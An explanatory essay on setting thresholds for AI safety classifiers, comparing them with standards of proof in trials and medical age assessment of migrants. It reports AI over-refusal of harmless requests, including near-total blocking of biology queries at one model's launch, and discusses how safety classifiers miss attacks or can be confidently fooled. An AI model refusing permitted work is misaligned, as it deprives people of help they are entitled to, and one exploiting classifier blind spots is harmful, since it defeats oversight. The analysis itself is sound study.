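*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of classifiers for Google's Gemini models, uses two thresholds on the score from a cheap probe, and only cases between them go to a more expensive check. The developer can save money by moving the thresholds closer together, but the probe then decides more of the doubtful cases alone. In the UK's initial age decision, borderline cases similarly go on to a fuller assessment.

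During development, Cunningham and colleagues set the final threshold so that their classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then measured how much harm the classifiers could catch within that limit.

### Anthropic's fall from 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic's first version of this system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had a refusal rate of 0.38% on real user traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% for the new version, measured between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where a system scores real traffic without affecting users. At these rates, refusals would fall from 3,800 to 500 per million queries.

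This is probably a large fall in false alarms, as the company says, but both figures count all flags, including correct ones. Some of the 500 flagged queries may have been harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of queries.

The size of the improvement also depends on which system the new one is compared with. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, and it flagged only 0.073% of production traffic. The new system flagged about a third less than that version. The rest of the drop from 0.38% must come from other differences, such as the models, the traffic or the thresholds.

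A company can reduce flags by raising its threshold, so we also need to know whether misses increased. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 on the rebuilt older one. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four failures, so the improvement may be partly luck. Still, there is no sign that Anthropic reduced false alarms by accepting more misses.

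An average over all traffic can also hide a much higher error rate for some users. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, which contains much harder scientific questions. Most people never ask a chatbot about advanced chemistry, so they pull the average down, but a chemist who uses one every day would be wrongly flagged far more often. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, which suggests that the smaller ones couldn't interpret the chemistry well enough.

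### How average accuracy hid a worse classifier

Developers can let a classifier reason about a text in writing before it chooses "Safe" or "Unsafe". To test whether this helps, Chegini and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to detect unsafe text and ran it with and without reasoning on nine sets of prompts and responses.

| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
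|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Unsafe text caught at 1% false alarms | 40.0% | 13.8% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would turn reasoning on. But if a company could tolerate false alarms on no more than 1% of safe text, its classifier would then catch only about a third as much unsafe text as it would with reasoning off.

The problem didn't show up in the accuracy figure because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls. A safe message counts as one error whether it scores 0.51 or 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe text but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe text. To cut false alarms to 1%, the researchers had to raise the threshold. A small increase is enough to clear a safe message that scores 0.51, but not one that scores 0.99.

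Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 safe messages. To keep false alarms to 1%, it can flag only ten of them, so the threshold must be above the other 990 scores. If the highest-scoring safe messages score around 0.7, a threshold of 0.8 avoids flagging them and still catches many harmful messages. If 50 safe messages score 0.99, the threshold must be above 0.99, and the classifier misses most of the harmful messages.

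Reasoning pushed the classifier's scores towards 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. One harmless prompt asked for the script of a one-minute YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The classifier initially gave it a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised that to 99% as it wrote about people who might be vulnerable to scams. Scores generally rose in the same way across the false alarms in the test sets. On two of the nine sets, the reasoning classifier caught nothing unsafe with false alarms limited to 1%.

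Combining the scores from the two modes recovered most of the benefits of each. But if only 100 messages in a million are harmful, even the better classifier would flag about 10,000 harmless messages to catch 40 harmful ones. That might be acceptable for the low-compute first stage of a two-stage system, but no company could reasonably ban people on that basis.

### Moving the answers instead of the threshold

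Errors are most common near the threshold, where a small change in the score changes the outcome. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose training the chatbot to avoid answers with scores near the threshold. Their method, *Boundary Guidance*, applies to systems in which a classifier checks each answer before the user sees it.

Developers often train chatbots to write answers that the classifier will let through. Ball and Haupt argue that this encourages answers that score just below the threshold, and some of those will be harmful. They reward distance from the threshold instead:

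reward = usefulness + |score − 0.5|

During training, the chatbot writes an answer, another model rates its usefulness, and the safety classifier scores it for harm. The answer gets a bonus equal to the distance between its harm score and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that scores 0.45 gets a bonus of only 0.05, while answers that score 0.02 or 0.98 get 0.48. Clearly harmful answers get a large bonus because the classifier can easily block them before they reach anyone.

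If higher scores mean a higher probability of harm, the best threshold is the score at which showing an answer and blocking it are equally good. If one were better there, the company would do better to move the threshold. Showing the answer is better below the threshold, and blocking it is better above. The company therefore gains least from answers that score exactly at the threshold.

Ball and Haupt tried the method on four open models, and harmfulness fell for all four. On prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, the share of one 7-billion-parameter model's answers scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%. Across all the prompts, the average harmfulness rating that another AI model gave its answers fell from 0.19 to 0.04, with almost no change in helpfulness.

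But the method depends heavily on the classifier. When Ball and Haupt used a weaker classifier and dropped the usefulness reward, the same chatbot's helpfulness rating fell from 2.99 to 2.10. They also warn that training could produce more answers that the classifier misjudges with high confidence. Chegini and colleagues' results make that a serious concern for classifiers that reason.

Age assessment has no equivalent method, because an official cannot make a 17-year-old look more clearly like a child. An AI company can use the method only on its chatbot's answers. Bans and police reports depend mainly on what users write, and users will keep sending ambiguous messages.

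### How often harmless requests get refused

Published over-refusal rates in 2026 range from zero to nearly 100%, mostly because testers disagree about what counts as harmless and which safeguards to leave on. The table includes outside tests reported in the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* and false-alarm rates for Chegini and colleagues' reasoning classifier.

| System | What counts as harmless | Refused or flagged |
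|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, without and with claude.ai instructions | Sensitive requests that are appropriate to answer | 0% and 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5, same two settings | The same | 0.09% and 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, same two settings | The same | 0.59% and 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5, same two settings | The same | 0.01% and 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5 as launched, tested by Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
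| Reasoning classifier, threshold 0.5 | Text labelled safe in ToxicChat | 6.7% |
| The same classifier and threshold | Responses labelled safe in HarmBench | 44.1% |

Claude Fable 5 has reported refusal rates of 0.01% and nearly 100%, and both can be right. For its system card, Anthropic tested requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages with its production classifiers switched off, so the low rates measure only trained refusals. The rate of nearly 100% comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, which tested the model with its classifiers on. Anthropic had deliberately launched the product with almost all biology queries blocked.

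Anthropic said that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026, it rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often.

Some of the remaining blocks are deliberate too. Anthropic's classifier covers clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests (which could serve good or bad purposes), and a *safety margin* of requests that are very likely harmless. The system card defines false positives as uses the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking a vaccine researcher's dual-use question is not a false positive, because Anthropic intended to block it, even though the researcher's project is legitimate and the researcher would call the block a false alarm.

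The choice of harmless material similarly affects the benchmark results. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so even the safe responses discuss dangerous subjects, and the classifier flagged almost half of those responses. The Gemini study measures false alarms separately on random traffic and on harmless prompts chosen because they are hard to classify. Separate rates are more useful than a single average because a company can see whether false alarms fall on everyone or mainly on people who work with sensitive subjects.

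Reducing one kind of error can still increase the other. In cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but Anthropic reported that it also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled both harmful and harmless requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though its safety overview gives no rates.

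## First view: set the threshold by expected cost

When a company moves its threshold, it usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Supporters of the expected-cost view, who include economists, decision theorists and some legal scholars, want the company to decide how bad each kind of error is and then calculate the threshold from that. They argue that nobody can avoid the comparison. An official who treats people as adults at a 75% probability but not at 74% is already accepting some number of children treated as adults for each adult treated as a child, even if the official has never thought about it. If the official writes that number down, other people can at least argue with it.

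### Calculating the threshold

Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the company acts, it makes a mistake only when the message is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the company doesn't have to express them in money. High stakes alone don't justify a high threshold, because if both errors become ten times worse, the threshold stays the same.

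Suppose a company thinks that answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Then F is 1, M is 9, and the threshold is 0.1. If there is a 60% probability that the message about a former employer is part of a planned attack, refusing has an expected cost of 0.4 and answering has an expected cost of 5.4, so the company should refuse. It should also refuse if the probability is 15%, because that is still above the threshold.

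Now suppose the company is deciding whether to call the police about the same message, and thinks a false alarm would be nine times as bad as a miss. F is 9, M is 1, and the threshold is 0.9. At 60%, the expected cost is 3.6 for reporting and 0.6 for not reporting. The company should refuse the request but not call the police.

M counts only the harm that calling the police would have prevented, so the ratio can be nine to one against calling even when a miss could mean a death. If the message is so vague that the police could probably do nothing with it, a report achieves little even when the suspicion is right, while a mistaken report may still put someone in a cell. If the user has named a victim and a date, M is much larger and the threshold much lower.

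### Reading thresholds backwards

We can also work out the cost ratio from a threshold. If someone acts once the probability reaches t, then F/M = t / (1 − t).

Developers commonly set safety classifiers to flag content at a score of 0.5, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of such classifiers in Southeast Asian languages. With calibrated scores, 0.5 is the right threshold only if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. Few companies would consider refusing a harmless chemistry question as bad as providing a working recipe for nerve gas.

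Other developers choose the threshold that gives the highest F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. *FlexGuard* (2026), which describes a classifier with adjustable strictness, does this by default when it has labelled examples. But F1 doesn't account for which error is worse, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out in an audit of models that either act automatically or send a case for review.

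As an alternative, FlexGuard sets fixed cut-offs on a 100-point scale, at 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. If the scores were probabilities, the strict setting would imply that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the loose setting that a false alarm is one and a half times as bad as a miss. The scores are risk ratings, so these ratios are rough, but a customer would still learn more from them than from the words "strict" and "loose".

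The United States uses an explicit probability threshold for age assessment. The Office of Refugee Resettlement (ORR) cares for children who arrive without a parent or legal papers. Its *Policy Guide* requires the examining doctor to report the probability that a person is 18 or over. If that probability is 75% or more, and ORR has considered it together with all the other evidence, ORR must treat the person as an adult. Since 0.75 divided by 0.25 is 3, the threshold implies that treating a child as an adult is three times as bad as treating an adult as a child.

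This rule is still in force. A July 2026 copy of ORR's revision record shows that the agency last changed the instructions on 1 August 2024, without altering their substance. In 2022 it had removed bone assessments because the Department of Homeland Security doesn't accept them, so the medical evidence now comes mainly from teeth. The regulation behind the guide, 45 CFR 410.1703, which CustomsMobile reproduced in February 2026, is worded a little more strictly. It requires ORR to find that someone is an adult only if the medical probability is at least 75% *and* the evidence as a whole indicates adulthood.

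The three-to-one ratio therefore applies only to the medical evidence. A medical result can't decide a case alone, and the guide resolves borderline results in favour of childhood, so in practice ORR may give children more protection than the ratio suggests.

A more serious problem is that the doctor's percentage depends on an assumed base rate. Of the three probabilities calculated earlier for the same wisdom tooth (91%, 77% and 53%), only the first two meet ORR's threshold. The choice of base rate could affect a young person more than a change in the cost ratio from three to two.

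Bushway (2013), in *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios in Two Settings*, applied the same backwards reasoning to hiring and estimated the cost ratio that would justify using people's prison records. An employer that rejects everyone with a record can then ask whether it agrees with that ratio.

### How lawyers have argued about the rule

In 1968, John Kaplan, an American law professor, applied this reasoning to trials. He argued that a jury should convict when the expected cost of convicting is lower than that of acquitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the standard examples. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury needs a 90% probability of guilt. In a civil dispute where both errors are equally bad, it needs just over 50%, which matches the balance of probabilities standard.

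Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer, attacked the idea in 1971. He feared that jurors with a formula would see their task as mechanical and stop using their own judgement about the defendant. He also thought it was worse for a court to announce that it will convict despite a measured 5% chance of innocence than to make an occasional mistake, because the announcement tells the defendant that the court finds this risk acceptable.

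The Stanford Encyclopedia answers the first worry by arguing that thresholds can vary with the costs in each case, so nobody has to apply them mechanically. That works less well for AI companies, whose classifiers apply thresholds mechanically to millions of messages. Tribe's suggestion suits them better. If anyone was going to use such a formula, he wanted lawmakers to do it in advance for the whole system, so that jurors wouldn't have to put a value on each defendant's conviction. An AI company can likewise set its cost ratios before it knows whose messages it will classify.

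Tribe also argued that there may be no single threshold, because convicting an innocent person is worse when the court had serious doubts than when guilt seemed certain. DeKay (1996) answered this in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* for the simplest case, in which each cost changes in a straight line as the probability of guilt rises. Acquitting is better at a probability of zero, and convicting is better at a probability of one. The curve comparing their expected costs can change direction at most once, so it crosses from favoring acquittal to favoring conviction at a single point. The changing costs move this threshold but don't add another.

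Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, agreed that courts should weigh consequences but thought that lawyers had left most of them out. He compared courts with doctors deciding whether to operate. A sensible doctor weighs how much surgery would help a sick patient against how much it would harm a healthy one. The doctor would not ask only whether the patient is more likely than not to be ill, or rely on a maxim that it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy patient.

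People, unlike diseases, also change their behavior in response to the threshold. If courts punish on weaker evidence, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless acts that might look suspicious, which Kaplow calls chilling. He would demand strong evidence where there is a lot of harmless activity to chill and the harmful acts do little damage, and accept weaker evidence where the harmful acts are terrible and easy to deter.

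A stricter standard can lead to more mistaken punishments. If it deters fewer crimes, the police open more investigations, any of which can lead to the wrong person. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) similarly criticises comparing errors one case at a time and ignoring their effects on the whole system.

For an AI company, the simple formula fits refusals best, because a refusal prevents harm directly, much like refusing to license a dangerous drug. Bans and police reports work partly by deterrence. They may also frighten away people with harmless questions, such as a novelist researching a murder or a teenager who wants to talk about self-harm. The company can still use the formula for bans and reports, but it has to include these effects in F and M.

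### Why a cost ratio is not a ratio of errors

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many readers have turned this into a cost ratio of ten to one, which gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2018) also interprets such remarks by judges as estimates of cost. A court with this threshold will not necessarily acquit ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts.

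DeKay showed that the 91% threshold can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent. The two invented courts below each try 1,000 people, use this threshold and have perfectly calibrated probabilities.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of guilt | 95% for 900 people, 5% for 100 | 99% for 500 people, 80% for 500 |
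| People convicted | 900 | 500 |
| Innocent people convicted | 45 | 5 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 5 | 400 |
| Guilty acquitted per innocent convicted | About 0.1 | 80 |

Court A convicts nine innocent people for every guilty person it acquits, almost the reverse of Blackstone's ratio. To reach ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction, it would have to acquit about 307 of the 900 people it thinks are 95% likely to be guilty. That would spare about 15 innocent people and free about 292 guilty ones. Even if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the change would prevent harm equivalent to about 150 wrongful acquittals while causing about 292. DeKay concluded that aiming for a particular ratio of errors is a mistake, and Laudan (2012), in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, also rejects Blackstone's ratio as a way to set the standard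 of proof.

If the probabilities are calibrated, a court that convicts only above 91% can expect at most about 9% of its convictions to be wrong. Likewise, an AI company that calls the police only above 90% can expect at most 10% of its reports to be false alarms. But neither threshold limits the total number of innocent people affected, or the share of all innocent people who are affected. Capping either number requires a different rule.

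### When people disagree about the costs

Suppose a refugee charity thinks that treating a child as an adult is 20 times as bad as treating an adult as a child, while a council that runs children's homes thinks it is only twice as bad. The charity's threshold for treating someone as an adult is a 20/21 (about 95%) probability of adulthood, and the council's is 2/3 (about 67%). They disagree only about people whose probability of adulthood falls between those two thresholds.

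When people disagree about costs, the most attractive feature of the expected-cost view is that two organisations that sound completely opposed may still agree about most cases. How many cases they disagree about depends on the evidence. Almost nobody would fall in the disputed range if everyone had a genuine birth certificate. But people assessed by a wisdom tooth that gives a probability of 77% or 91% are in the middle of that range.

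The method helps much less when people disagree about which error is worse. If a foster carer thinks that treating an adult as a child is five times as bad as the reverse, the carer's threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The disputed range then runs from 17% to 95% and probably includes most of the difficult cases.

AI developers sometimes avoid the dispute by letting each customer choose the threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), for example, describes a safety platform with adjustable sensitivity. Letting the customer choose is reasonable when the customer is the one harmed by both kinds of error, as a company might be with an internal coding tool. It doesn't settle a conflict between a chatbot's users and the people those users might hurt, because neither group is the customer.

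A company can compare its options across all the plausible ratios instead of choosing one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful. Filter A flags 90 of the harmful messages and 200 of the harmless ones, while Filter B flags 60 and 20. The table shows the total cost of each option, counting each less serious error as 1.

| Option | A miss is 9 times as bad | Both equally bad | A false alarm is 9 times as bad |
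|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 290 | 210 | 1,810 |
| Filter B | 380 | 60 | 220 |
| Flag everything | 900 | 900 | 8,100 |
| Flag nothing | 900 | 100 | 100 |

Filter A is best when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and Filter B is best when the two are equally bad. When a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the company should use neither filter. Filter A is better than Filter B only when a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm, so two people who put the ratio at seven and at twenty can agree on Filter A without agreeing on the ratio.

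A *cost curve* plots the same comparison, with the cost ratio along the bottom and the expected cost up the side. A *decision curve* plots the *net benefit* of each option, which is the share of all cases it flags correctly minus F/M times the share it flags wrongly. At every point on the graph, the classifier uses the threshold that the formula gives for that cost ratio. If the net benefit falls below zero, flagging nothing would be better.

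Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, trace graphs of this kind back to weather forecasting and credit Vickers and colleagues with developing decision curves for medicine. The graphs don't always show which classifier is best overall, since one may be better at some ratios and worse at others. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging performance over a limited range of plausible base rates. The charity and the council could do something similar for ratios between two and twenty, but they would still have to agree on the range and how much weight to give each part of it.

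*Safety-Flag* (2026) calculated the cost of several real moderation models at different base rates and cost ratios, and the best model changed with both. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest cost when at most 5% of content was harmful. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest cost only when harmful content was common and misses were weighted heavily. Qwen2.5-32B was best in most other conditions, although the researchers ran it only once. A company that picked its model from a single ranking could easily choose the wrong one for its own traffic.

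### When a score is not a probability

The formula needs a probability, and many classifiers don't provide one. If a company with a threshold of 0.1 treated the earlier score of 0.6 as a probability, it would refuse the message, even though the true probability of harm is 1 in 6,700, about 1/670 of the threshold.

The usual reply is to correct the scores first. Flores and colleagues add that the scores don't have to be accurate everywhere. If the threshold is 0.9, it doesn't matter whether messages scored at 0.3 are harmful half the time, because the company won't act on them either way. It only needs to know which cases are above 0.9. If people's thresholds range from 0.67 to 0.95, the scores need to be accurate across that range.

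*Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested the formula in practice, assuming that a wrong automatic action costs as much as ten reviews. This gives a threshold of 0.9 rather than 10/11, because a review costs the same whether or not the model was right. For one well-calibrated model, the average cost per item was 0.248 with that threshold and 0.234 with a threshold fitted to past data, so the formula did almost as well as fitting.

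At a ratio of 100 to 1, the results were mixed. The fitted threshold depended on a handful of errors, and for one model it cost 0.90 per item on new data, compared with 0.59 for the formula's threshold. But a standard correction for miscalibration raised another model's cost from 0.83 to 1.01. The correction adjusted all the scores together and didn't fix the few near the extreme threshold. Similar problems could affect decisions such as whether to report someone to the police, where a company may want a very high threshold and has few past cases to check it against.

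A threshold that used to work can also stop working after the classifier is retrained. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) finds that training on people's preferences between pairs of outputs can distort probabilities that were accurate before. Average error is a poor measure of the damage because an error, regardless of its size, changes a decision only if it moves a case across the threshold. A company that retrains its classifier should therefore check the threshold again.

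The choice of threshold may make little difference for classifiers that reason, like the one Chegini and colleagues tested. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from another such classifier were at zero or one, so moving the threshold from 0.67 to 0.95 would change almost none of its decisions. A similar classifier that gave a label without reasoning had well-calibrated scores.

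### Can a language model apply the costs itself?

A company could describe the costs to a language model and ask it to decide, instead of calculating a threshold. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on 200 cases from finance, medicine, education and other fields in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. One case described a student who had passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary support would cost 100, and failing to help a student who then dropped out would cost 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above about 9%.

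The researchers first asked the models for the probability without mentioning any costs. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence with the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Including the costs also changed the probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain.

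Step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models. Training on worked examples brought them below 2% for those three when the costs were described in familiar ways, but the models did less well with new kinds of description. Before training, when answering directly, the models correctly identified which costs the researchers had left out, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases.

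Yamin and colleagues note that earlier studies found the largest models fairly consistent. But companies often use small models as safety classifiers because they have to check so many messages. It would be safer to ask the model for a probability without telling it the costs, and let ordinary software compare that probability with the threshold. This would also keep the costs from influencing how the model interprets the evidence.

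### Harms that resist pricing

Many people think it makes no sense to say that detaining a 16-year-old with adults is 3 times, or 20 times, as bad as placing a 20-year-old among children. The two harms differ in kind and fall on different people, some of whom would reject any such ratio.

Supporters of the expected-cost view reply that officials have to act at some level of doubt, so refusing to discuss the trade-off doesn't avoid it. Officials can ask how many adults they would accept in children's homes to keep one child out of adult detention, and use the answer as the ratio, without having to value each harm separately.

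This reply only partly succeeds. An official may believe that detaining a child is wrong no matter how many adults it keeps out of children's homes, and still have to choose a threshold because some claimants are obviously adults. We can calculate a cost ratio of three to one from that threshold, but the official never agreed to it and might refuse to detain one more child even to keep four adults out. We can infer someone's cost ratio from their threshold only if they were trying to minimise total cost.

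The calculation is still a useful check. If a minister says that detaining a child is far worse than any other mistake, and the department's threshold implies it is only three times as bad, the minister should explain the difference or change the threshold.

### Should a base rate count against one person?

A probability depends partly on the base rate, which is a fact about a group. Philosophers of law have argued since the 1970s about whether a court may rely on such facts to act against an individual. In one standard case, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, so a court with a 91% threshold would convict him. If the court tried all 100 this way, it would convict them all, even though it knew that one was innocent.

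Most people feel this evidence isn't enough to convict anyone. The same difficulty could arise in age assessment. Suppose past records show that 80% of claimants from one country who arrived by a particular route were adults. An official with a threshold of 75% could treat the next claimant from that country who arrived by that route as an adult without meeting him.

Some supporters of the expected-cost view accept this result. They point out that all evidence puts people into groups. A court trusts an eyewitness because similar witnesses are usually right, even though eyewitnesses are often wrong. If statistics are more accurate than eyewitnesses, ignoring them leads to more mistakes and hurts more people.

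Others deny that 80% is the right figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who smokes and exercises regularly. If 3% of smokers and 0.1% of regular exercisers have lung cancer, neither figure is this person's risk. The claimant also belongs to many groups, and the share of adults may be much lower among people who travelled with a younger brother or who have school records. An official who has looked only at nationality and route has incomplete evidence, and so should be less confident. This is a good answer for most real cases, because the official can usually find out more, but it doesn't help with the prisoners, where there is nothing more to find out.

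Another reply is that punishing people on statistics alone weakens their incentive to behave well. If a prisoner will be convicted whether or not he joins the attack, he has less reason to stay out of it. Similarly, users have less reason to behave well if an AI company bans people because of their country or language. But this argument doesn't apply to the young claimant, because he can't change his age in response to the rule.

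The objection is much stronger when a company uses a high base rate to justify acting against someone than when it uses a low one to justify holding back. If an AI company ignored that only 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, it would mistake thousands of harmless messages for serious threats. It can use that base rate to interpret its scores and still require evidence from a person's own messages before it bans them or calls the police. The formula doesn't include that requirement, so a company that adds it has accepted that something other than probability and cost should count.

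## Second view: limit the graver error and give the benefit of the doubt

The expected-cost formula can't satisfy officials who refuse to trade a child's detention against any number of adults in children's homes. Supporters of the second view start from this refusal. They decide which error must not be traded against the other, limit how often it happens, and accept the resulting rate of the other error.

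The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, says in *Medical age assessment of juvenile migrants* that if protecting minors is "of overriding importance", reducing the risk of classifying them as adults comes first.

This view requires less agreement than setting a cost ratio does. The charity described earlier put the ratio at 20 and the council put it at 2, but both thought treating a child as an adult was the worse error. They might agree that it should happen to no more than one child in a hundred without agreeing on the ratio. The foster carer, who thinks treating an adult as a child is worse, would still object.

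### Capping one error

In 1933 two statisticians, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, worked out how to cap one error while making as few of the other as possible. Let α be the cap, the largest share of children whom officials may treat as adults. The officials then want to

minimise P(treated as a child, given an adult), while keeping P(treated as an adult, given a child) ≤ α.

The best rule uses the likelihood ratio. Officials should treat someone as an adult when

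P(this evidence, given an adult) / P(this evidence, given a child) ≥ k,

and set k as low as the cap allows.

Whatever kind of evidence officials act on, they will correctly identify some adults and wrongly classify some children as adults. They start with the evidence that identifies the most adults for each child misclassified, then move to the next best, until they reach the cap. Suppose an age assessment has four possible results, with these invented frequencies.

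| Result | Share of children who get it | Share of adults who get it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 30% | 300 |
| B | 0.9% | 27% | 30 |
| C | 9% | 27% | 3 |
| D | 90% | 16% | About 0.2 |

With a cap of 1%, officials treat people with result A or B as adults, and they treat 43% of adults as children. With a cap of 0.1%, they can treat only people with result A as adults, and they treat 70% of adults as children.

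This rule doesn't use the base rate, which is an advantage in age assessment because nobody knows it. But supporters of expected cost think that ignoring the base rate leads to inconsistent decisions. Suppose 500 of 1,000 claimants are children. Tightening the cap from 1% to 0.1% would keep 4 or 5 children from being treated as adults, but officials would treat 135 more adults as children, or 30 for each child protected. If only 100 of the 1,000 were children, the same change would protect about one child, and the ratio would be 270 to one, nine times as high.

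A defender of the cap can reply that a boy's claim to protection doesn't get weaker because more adults were on his boat. That is a good reason to keep the cap fixed once it is chosen, but it doesn't help much with choosing 1% over 0.1% or 5%. A cap of zero would usually mean treating nearly everyone as a child, so someone has to choose a number above zero, and it is hard to choose one sensibly without considering what happens to the adults.

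### The minimum age rule

To limit the graver error, forensic doctors can use the *minimum age* for a stage of development, which is the age of the youngest person in the reference sample who had reached it. Schmeling, Dettmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Forensic Age Estimation*, recommend using it when an authority needs the highest standard of proof that someone is an adult. If a doctor examines several parts of the body, the doctor uses the highest minimum age. The doctor reports that the person is over 18 only if this age is above 18.

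Schmeling and colleagues give the example of a young man from Somalia who said he was 17 and a half.

| Finding | Minimum age |
|---|---|
| Finished hand bones | 16.1 |
| Finished wisdom teeth | 17.3 |
| Collarbone at stage 3a, early in fusion | 16.4 |

His minimum age was therefore 17.3. His most likely age, judging by the collarbone, was 19.5, and his maximum was 22.3. An official who relied on the most likely age would have treated him as an adult. Under the minimum age rule, his claim was compatible with the findings and he might still be a minor.

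Thomas Nowotny, a German critic of medical age assessment, objects that hand bones can be mature at age 16.1 and wisdom teeth at 17.3, so neither can show that someone is 18. This is a serious criticism of any authority that treats a mature hand or wisdom tooth as proof of adulthood, but it has less force against the minimum age rule, which already prevents doctors from drawing that conclusion when they use these figures. In practice, doctors applying the rule rely on the collarbone, for which Schmeling and colleagues give a minimum age of 19 at stage 3c, when fusion is more than two-thirds complete, and 21 at stage 4.

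The rule therefore fails to identify many adults, as its supporters acknowledge. Someone who has just turned 18 will almost never have a collarbone at stage 3c, so the doctor cannot prove that they are an adult.

### Why the sample matters so much

Schmeling and colleagues write that the minimum age rule ensures that doctors never overestimate a person's age. This is true by definition within the reference sample, because nobody in it reached a given stage before the minimum age for that stage. But a boy outside the sample may have developed faster than anyone in it, and the rule could then overestimate his age.

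Suppose one 17-year-old boy in 100 has fully developed wisdom teeth. A study that includes 50 boys of that age has about a 61% chance of finding none of them (0.99^50). The researchers might then report a minimum age above 18, and doctors who relied on it would treat every such boy as an adult. The study would need about 300 boys aged 17 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

As a result, a small study tends to produce a higher minimum age than a large one, so the rule gives children less protection when it relies on a small study. A study with no participants under 18 could not produce a minimum below 18.

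Samples differ enough to change the outcome. The figure of 17.3 in the Somali man's case came from a study of black Africans. In *The time frame of third molar mineralization in a northern chinese population* (2025), the youngest male with mature wisdom teeth was 18.8 and the youngest female was 18.5. A doctor who applied the male figure to the same teeth would have reported that the Somali man was certainly an adult. Early developers in the northern Chinese population may really be older, or the study may have missed the earliest ones.

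Doctors have few good studies to choose from. The Swiss Society of Legal Medicine, SGRM (2022), cites a review in which only 21 of 591 studies of wisdom-tooth development met the reviewers' minimum scientific requirements.

Using several parts of the body adds another risk, because the highest minimum is too high if any of the minimums is too high for that person. If each of three had a 1% chance of being wrong for a particular boy, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 3%. An extra scan helps officials identify more adults, but it can also increase the chance that they treat a child as an adult.

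Illness can make the minimum too high as well, because some hormonal disorders speed up bone development. Schmeling and colleagues therefore want doctors to take a medical history and examine the person first. They report that in about 1% of cases the doctor finds something abnormal and cannot assess age.

### What 27 verified ages can tell us

*Forensic age assessments of alleged unaccompanied minors at the Medicolegal Institute* (Lossois, Cyteval and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 265 assessments that doctors in Montpellier did under these recommendations between 2018 and 2021. Everyone examined said they were under 18. The doctors concluded that 131 people (49%) were adults beyond reasonable doubt and that another 123 (46%) were probably adults.

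This rule can lead courts to treat many adults as minors. If the medical evidence were all a court had, the benefit of the doubt would require it to treat those 123 people as minors, even though the doctors thought most of them were adults.

In 234 cases the minimum age was higher than the age the person had given. In about 100 of these, the doctors had ruled out the claimed age without proving adulthood. For example, someone who says he is 15 may turn out to be at least 17. He has given the wrong age, perhaps on purpose, but he may still be a child.

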